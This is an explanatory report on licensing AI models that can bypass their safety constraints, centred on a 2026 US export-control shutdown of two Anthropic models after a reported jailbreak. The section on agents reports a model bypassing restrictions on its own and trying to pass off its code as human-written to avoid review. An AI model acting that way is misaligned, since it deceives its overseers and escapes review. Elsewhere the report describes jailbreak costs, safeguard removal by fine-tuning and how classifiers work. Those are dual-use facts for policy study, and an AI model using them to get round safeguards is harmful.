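# Licensing AI systems that can bypass their own safety constraints

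## Which AI systems can bypass their safety constraints, and what would a licence cover?

Under a proposed licensing scheme for AI systems that can bypass their own safety constraints, a company or person would need official permission before building, releasing or using such a system. The licensing authority could attach conditions to the permission and withdraw it. The proposal mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers limit what these models will do with safeguards, which include trained refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. A bypass is any event in which a system does what its safeguards exist to prevent, whether the developer, a user or the system itself causes it.

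*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a framework from two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, that would have licensed advanced models. Licensing became a practical matter in June 2026, when the US government responded to a reported bypass by placing export controls (rules that require a licence before a technology may go to foreign countries or persons) on two new models from the US developer Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

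### Layers of safeguards

A language model learns its skills from very large amounts of text, and the skills that let it repair software also help it attack it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), every known safeguard has flaws, so developers use several in sequence and count on one to stop what another lets through. The report calls this strategy defence in depth.

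Developers can first limit a model's dangerous abilities by removing harmful material from its training data. But the datasets are too large for anyone to check completely, and removing material can also weaken useful skills. Developers therefore also train models to refuse harmful requests. People rate a model's answers, and further training steers it towards the kind they rate well. In adversarial training, developers also write attacks and train the model to resist them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a game of cat and mouse, since a developer needs an example of a failure before it can train against it. Refusal training generally leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and changes only when the model gives it out.

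Other layers sit outside the model. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Monitoring means searching many conversations for patterns of misuse, often after the misuse has happened. Access limits determine who may have an account, which version they get and which tools the system can use. An operator can alter or switch off any of these layers without changing the model.

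OpenAI follows the same pattern, combining trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse. It reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests for cyber jailbreaks (bypasses caused by a user's input), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement by the company's own measure, but it still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

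### One model in two versions

A model can retain abilities that its safeguards block. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both run on the same weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards.

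Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published at launch, also lists a classifier for work on building frontier models and describes how the cybersecurity filter works. A probe monitors the main model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate model. Both results determine whether the conversation is blocked.

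Anthropic released Mythos 5 first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government, and lifted the cyber safeguards for them. It planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. A developer can therefore set safeguards differently for different groups of users. It can also keep some safeguards for everyone, as Anthropic does by storing all traffic on both models for 30 days to detect attacks.

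Anthropic tested its models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 captured 78% of the available markers of progress, and Opus 4.8 captured 40%. On the same test, the Fable 5 safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8. If that is right, the classifiers and a list of approved customers separate the public from the stronger cyber model.

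Mythos 5 is a reduced-safeguard version, meaning that its developer deliberately supplies it with fewer safeguards than the public version has. A controlled exception is permission for named users to have such a version, and developers often grant it through "trusted access" programmes.

### Three routes to a bypass

A system may do what its public safeguards are meant to prevent because the developer supplied it that way, because a user defeated the safeguards, or because the system exceeded its authority on its own. A licensing law would apply to different people in each case.

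**Supply by the developer.** Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 ready for cyber work, so customers don't have to trick it into doing that work. Anthropic also made a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards against harmful answers, and its own staff and outside experts used it for testing. A law could license the developer to supply such versions and the customer to hold one. This is the easiest case to license because a regulator can identify and locate both parties. Theft is harder to address. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. A licence could require better security from the developer, but it would not restrain the thief.

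Users can defeat a hosted model's safety constraints with jailbreaks, which range from narrow ones that unlock a single behaviour to universal ones that unlock a whole class. Writers disagree about where to draw the line. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reserves "universal" for added text that works across many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the word for an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. A statute that relied on the term would have to choose between such definitions.

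People who jailbreak a model to misuse it will not apply for permission, so the duty to hold a licence would have to fall on whoever offers the model, with resistance to jailbreaks as a condition. That may mean more than one company, since Anthropic also sells Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A user licence could still let security researchers lawfully attack a model and report what they find.

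Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can run and alter a copy. A person who runs the model at home can leave out the developer's classifiers, and the developer cannot see the conversations. The model keeps its trained refusals, but further training can undo them. Some developers try "unlearning", which suppresses dangerous knowledge the model already has, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed it. Leaving the material out of the training data is more durable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts its advantage over defences added later at a factor of ten, with some risk to useful abilities.

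A law could license the original developer before it publishes the model, the platform that hosts the files, or the person who alters them. Only the developer can act before copies spread, and nobody can recall them afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that it remains unsettled who should be responsible for an altered model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers of open-weight models seldom report on resistance to tampering or on tests of it, so regulators would also start with little information.

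AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, sometimes bypass a restriction on their own because it blocks the result a user requested. During internal use before launch, Anthropic saw Mythos 5 do this about as often as the previous model. In one case the model tried to pass off its code as a human's, which would have avoided a second review. Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception, and the company rates the overall risk from such behaviour as very low. OpenAI also treats harmful cyber actions as possible results of "misuse or misalignment", and says it strengthened its protections against both.

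An AI system is not a legal person and cannot hold a licence. The possible licence holders are the developer that trained it and the business that gave it tools, passwords and a task. Anthropic made these observations inside the company, before any customer had the model, so a licence that began at public release would have come too late to cover them. Smith makes a similar point about theft, arguing that rules that cover only deployment miss the risks that arise while a model is still in training.

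### The parts of a licence

Drafters of a licensing law must first decide which activity needs a licence. Smith divides frontier model development into assembling computing hardware, training and deployment, and shows how each could be licensed. For example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A threshold would then determine which systems need a licence, based on computing power, scores in tests of dangerous ability, or how easily the safeguards can be bypassed.

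Smith considers three possible licensing authorities for the United States: the Department of Commerce, which has experience with export controls; the Department of Energy, which has the national laboratories; and a new agency. He finds that none is a clear fit, and notes that most of the people with the necessary expertise work in industry and universities. He suggests that a licence should require security against theft, testing before and after release, and monitoring of the model in use.

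A licensing scheme also needs rules for inspection, withdrawal and appeal. Inspection is the authority's power to check, through records, site visits or its own tests, that the holder keeps to the conditions. Withdrawal ends the permission, and the law has to state the grounds and the notice period. Withdrawing a licence shuts down a hosted model's service, but for an open-weight model it can only stop future releases and doesn't affect weights already released. An appeal lets the holder contest a refusal or withdrawal before a court or tribunal, and someone must decide whether the service keeps running in the meantime.

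What a licence covers matters as much as its conditions. A developer licence covers a company and its general practices, so one bad release could put all of its products at risk. A model licence covers a particular trained model, so it would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, as a single item. A deployment licence covers a model together with its safeguards and intended customers, so it would treat the two separately. A user licence covers the customer, such as a Glasswing member that wants Mythos 5 for defensive work. The deployment is the more natural unit for a risk that depends on which safeguards are switched on and for whom, but a deployment licence would not cover training or internal use.

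Other instruments resemble a licence and often appear beside it in the same bill. They differ in whether the activity may begin without permission.

| Instrument | What the law requires | When the state can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer tells an authority what it is doing and may then proceed | Only under some other power |
| Audit | An outside examiner checks the developer against a standard and reports | Only if another rule gives the report consequences |
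| Liability | The developer pays for harm that the law attributes to it | Usually after the harm, through a court |
| Licence | The developer or user obtains permission first and keeps to its conditions | Before the start, or later by withdrawal |
| Ban | Nobody may carry out the activity | At any time, with no permission on offer |

In practice, licensing overlaps with other kinds of regulation. Smith's licensing scheme begins with registration, and a licence may require an annual audit. A ban with exceptions for named users works much like a user licence.

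### "Designed to" and "capable of"

A rule can cover systems designed to override safeguards or systems capable of overriding them. The choice greatly changes which systems the rule covers, even though the wordings sound similar.

A rule for systems "designed to" bypass safety constraints would depend on what each system was made to do. It would cover the many open-weight models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards, and software built to produce jailbreaks. It would also cover some safety tools, because developers use automated attackers to find weak points in their own classifiers, and FAR.AI built a toolkit of that kind for its leaderboard. Whether it would cover Mythos 5 is arguable. Anthropic removed the cyber safeguards itself, so the model has none left to override in that field, and a drafter who wanted to include reduced-safeguard versions would be safer naming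 them. The rule would not cover Fable 5 or an ordinary agent that exceeds its instructions, since nobody designed either to bypass its constraints.

"Capable of" refers to what can happen, so it may cover every current model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. CNAS attributes the weakness to machine learning itself, because a model learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and no set of examples defines that boundary perfectly.

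The newest evidence is more mixed. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated what a universal jailbreak would cost to find. For $58 it found one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and it broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its method would probably have to spend more than $14,000. FAR.AI warns that it tried only a selection of attacks and that a skilled attacker would do better. AISI had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short early test. It is fair to assume that every model has some narrow jailbreak, but not that a universal one has been demonstrated for each.

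A legislature could therefore define the threshold by how much a bypass costs or how broadly it works. A limit of $1,000 on FAR.AI's scale would have put two of those four models on each side. Without such a limit, "capable of" covers nearly every system in the industry, including small chatbots whose worst output is merely offensive.

Taken literally, both wordings also exclude a model that its developer releases without safeguards, however dangerous it is, because it has none to override. To cover such a model, the threshold has to be based on dangerous abilities, with adequate safeguards as a condition of the licence.

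## What happened when the US government required a licence after a reported bypass?

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce exempted some users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. The licence requirement was the US government's first intervention to limit the release of a frontier model, and it came ten days after President Donald Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI.

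### The executive order of 2 June

Trump set out a voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test what AI models can do in cybersecurity, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Agencies may share their assessments with developers where they think it appropriate, but the order doesn't require them to publish the threshold.

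The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so ordinary customers could wait longer than a month.

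Under section 3(c), nobody may read these provisions as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers stay out or if officials define covered models too narrowly. However, the disclaimer in section 3(c) applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including Commerce's powers over exports.

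### From release to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June and had heard no objection. Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 give information useful in a cyberattack.

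*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon first told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call he had scheduled with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

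Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An unnamed source at Anthropic said that a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details about the threat. The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

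Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including US residents and Anthropic employees.

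The order didn't cover Americans. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, a US citizen who knew Amazon's technique could lawfully have kept using it. The order removed the risk of a jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American and chose to block everyone.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Officials and advisers supplied reasons afterwards, most of them anonymously.

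David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had led White House policy on AI, gave the fullest on-the-record account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed it as minor and refused to fix it. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls as a last resort.

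A senior White House official also said that the NSA had verified Amazon's work, according to We Got This Covered, a general news site. This would be the strongest part of the government's case, because a body with its own experts would have tested the claim. But the official is unnamed, and it is unclear from the statement what the NSA verified. The agency could have confirmed that the technique worked without finding that it gave an attacker much help.

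A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on Washington Post reporting, trace the suspicion to the list of organisations that received the first Mythos model in the spring. The administration approved 111 of them, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

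Anthropic disputes parts of this. Its spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak, and a source close to the company said Anthropic had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But an export control fits a worry about China much better than a worry about jailbreaks. If the worry about China weighed heavily in the decision, stronger safeguards on Fable 5 might not have prevented the order.

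Officials had no plans to restrict other developers in the same way. One told Axios that no other model surpassed Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This was in effect a threshold, which developers learned about from a news report.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.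 It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set in law by Congress and based on technical facts.

Anthropic gave a longer account on 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic had first mentioned only that Fable 5 found flaws, but it now acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. It still maintained that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

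The public account of this evidence comes largely from Anthropic, an interested party that was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. Amazon declined to discuss the details. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic gave her the report.

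Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be striking support from the department that imposed the controls, but this account also comes from Anthropic. The evidence suggests that Amazon's technique was modest, though the NSA may have seen something that neither Amazon nor Anthropic has described.

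### How the order worked in law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally controls exports by listing goods, software and technology, some of which need a licence to be sent to certain places or people. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, get their authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have controlled model weights in this way, but the Trump administration abandoned it.

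BIS can bypass the lists by confidentially informing one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

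Lutnick claimed two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic, and lawyers at Mayer Brown explain both on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military intelligence work in certain countries, including China and Russia.

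Section 744.22 concerns named countries, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read section 4817 as requiring.

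The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This rule could plausibly cover an Anthropic engineer who works directly with a model's weights and is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

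An ordinary customer, by contrast, sends a prompt to a model on a server in a data centre and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the server. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies had relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill had not become law by June, and its supporters probably would not have needed it if Commerce already had the power.

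Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds one possible answer from Commerce unpersuasive, namely that a foreign laboratory could use its access for distillation, which may gradually give away the technology itself. The essay points to how the Regulations treat ordinary software. Programs run as object code, a form that people can barely read, and the deemed-export rule leaves it out even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat the chance of reconstruction as harmless for software but decisive for AI models.

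Rozenshtein also raises the theory that the controlled technology is the model's output. The Regulations define technology to include information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory would avoid the problem of remote access, since every answer reaches the user. But in his letter, Lutnick named the models without identifying any category of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help to make.

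The legal basis for applying the order to ordinary users looks weak, though it looks stronger for staff who handle the weights. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible on 15 June, but Bloomberg didn't publish the letter until the next day, so he had to infer its grounds. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

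### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build those.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but kept the right to change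 the list at any time. Fable 5 still required a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to recipients the government had approved. In effect, the Commerce Department had granted a controlled exception, and it was willing to rely on a list of approved recipients before it would rely on classifiers.

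Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report, and it says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assign its own technical staff to work with the testers. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had secured "alignment" with US interests.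 Fable 5 could still be jailbroken after those two weeks, so officials must have settled for a fix for one technique and closer cooperation.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US litigation software company, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also stated in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to models in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. The company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

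Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, discussing the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026), said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended before a court decided whether remote access to a model is an export, so it does not prevent Commerce from using the same theory again.

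### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 26 June suggested a wider policy rather than one aimed only at Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and at the government's request it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the change "bad news".

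OpenAI described a request and mentioned no legal order. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step towards wider release and said such reviews were not sustainable. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

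Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the approvals were an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying the government had not hired the experts such reviews need. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, told Semafor that the department had handled Anthropic well and had taken only two weeks.

The voluntary framework under Trump's order could have replaced these improvised arrangements with known rules. Agencies had until 1 August to finish it. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear how the review process would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether participation would really be voluntary. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish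 it. It was still unpublished on 13 October 2026, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unknown which models the framework covers, who may see the text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Was this "de facto licensing"?

A person familiar with the events used the phrase "de-facto licensing regime" in speaking to Axios the day after the shutdown, and commentators soon adopted it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) applied it to the executive order itself, arguing that the voluntary testing programme was really a compulsory approval scheme and citing the actions against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Lee (2026) took the same view in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, as did Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

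The words "de facto" understate what Commerce did to Anthropic, which faced a legal licence requirement backed by penalties. The requirement covered only Anthropic's exports of two models, but it became a general ban once the company shut everyone out. OpenAI had no comparable legal duty, as far as its own account shows. It could have refused the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. The Center for American Progress treats that example as an implicit threat to every developer. This is a reasonable inference from the timing, although there is no direct evidence of a threat to OpenAI.

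| Part of a licence | Anthropic, from 12 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before the activity | Yes, with civil and criminal penalties | In practice, through a government request |
| Licensing authority | Commerce Department | "The administration", with no single body named |
| Conditions | An approved list for Mythos 5, a new classifier and promises of cooperation | A small group of partners known to the government |
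| Inspection | CAISI tested the safeguards, by Anthropic's account | OpenAI previewed the model's abilities for officials |
| Withdrawal | Lutnick could change the terms or the list | No stated rule |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None announced | None announced |
| Appeal | None announced; one customer sued | None announced |

The licence requirement had most of the parts of a licensing law that give the government control over a developer, but lacked the parts that limit the government. When the four House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, they had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to grant a licence or lift the requirement, how long a decision would take, and who would make it. A working licensing law would set these out before anyone applied.

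The lack of criteria mattered most in practice. Anthropic couldn't have known before 9 June that one narrow jailbreak would be enough to trigger a shutdown, and OpenAI couldn't tell what GPT-5.6 had to achieve to win approval. Without deadlines, neither company could promise its customers a date. Because there was no appeal, Anthropic could contest the technical evidence only in private talks with the officials who had already acted on it. The lack of criteria, deadlines and appeals also leaves officials free to treat similar companies differently.

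The executive order would not fill these gaps even if developers followed it exactly. Its 30-day limit applies to the government's access to a model, and the order sets no deadline for officials to approve a release. Under Section 5, it also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The August framework may contain criteria and deadlines, but customers and outside experts haven't seen it, so they can't hold officials to it.

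## What is the case for strict licensing?

Under strict licensing, a developer would have to convince a public authority that a frontier model is safe enough before releasing it, and perhaps before training it. The authority could refuse permission. People can support such a scheme without approving of the Commerce Department's June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls that order "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the release, but still argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

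### How the proposal developed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of the case, written by 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities spread quickly once they exist. They wanted governments to begin with safety standards and reporting duties, and to require licences only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and only where weaker rules looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

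ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, proposes an independent US regulator in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs. A data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ of these operations a second, and would have to check who its customers are. This threshold is low, since a data centre running at exactly that speed would take about three years to reach the training threshold. A business building an application on a licensed model would also need a licence and would have to declare the application's purpose. ControlAI would also forbid AI systems of any size from improving other AI systems.

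On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 came out and two days before the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier AI. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the technology to cars, aircraft and medicines. He proposed tests like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic had asked for less in earlier years because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and Amodei feared that binding rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, showed that binding rules are now needed. According to a company summary with the same title as his essay, the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and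 browser.

Amodei also writes that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, a practice that ControlAI's ban would presumably stop. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his own plan already went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

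Anthropic's detailed proposal is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would instead have developers regularly engage an independent evaluator, and let a government agency act when it finds one of a few listed violations. These include a missing evaluation and a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer's further releases, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Developers would not need permission for each release, so the proposal is not licensing in the full sense.

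OpenAI published a weaker plan eight days before Anthropic published its own. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank.

### Harm to outsiders

When a product is dangerous mainly to the people who buy it, its maker has some commercial reason to make it safer. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a risky one. But if criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have dealt with the developer, so it can't press for safety by paying less. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality. Anderljung and colleagues start from the same idea and want guardrails to keep the pursuit of innovation from imposing excessive costs on society.

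Customers may prefer weaker safeguards. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June flags more harmless requests during routine coding. These interruptions affect programmers, but most of the benefit goes to other people whose systems the model might otherwise help to attack. A developer competing for programmers therefore has a reason to relax its safeguards, even if it wants to be careful.

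This is a good argument for some kind of public intervention, but it doesn't show that governments must require permission in advance. They deal with many external costs, such as pollution, through taxes and lawsuits as well as permits.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, which is acceptable if someone can repair the damage or compensate the victims. Supporters of licensing think some harm from AI would be irreparable. Anthropic limits its framework to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It chose these because it considers the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. An epidemic that began with an engineered virus would keep spreading whatever a court later decided about the developer. Anderljung and colleagues likewise describe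 penalties as a response after the fact and licensing as prevention.

Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, so for hosted models a government could rely more on a power to suspend services quickly. But suspension would still come too late if someone needed only a few days of access to learn how to make a weapon.

Some of the danger arises before release, through theft or internal use. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider a second licence, for development, which could require security against theft and a risk assessment before training starts. Amodei does not currently go this far, but he expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-usable nuclear material, and that governments might then need stricter rules than he now proposes.

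### Who should decide

A developer that releases a model has decided how much danger is acceptable. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 based on its own judgement that the overall risk from the model's unauthorised behaviour was very low. The company may well have been right, but the people who would suffer if it was wrong had no part in the decision. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears.

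Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, applies the principle to safety standards. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers have the deepest technical knowledge and should advise the government, but argues that companies which might benefit from weak oversight must not write their own rules. The public may agree. Anderljung and colleagues cite two US polls in which 52% and 70% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. The polls date from 2022 and 2023, before anyone had seen how a licence requirement affects a product in daily use.

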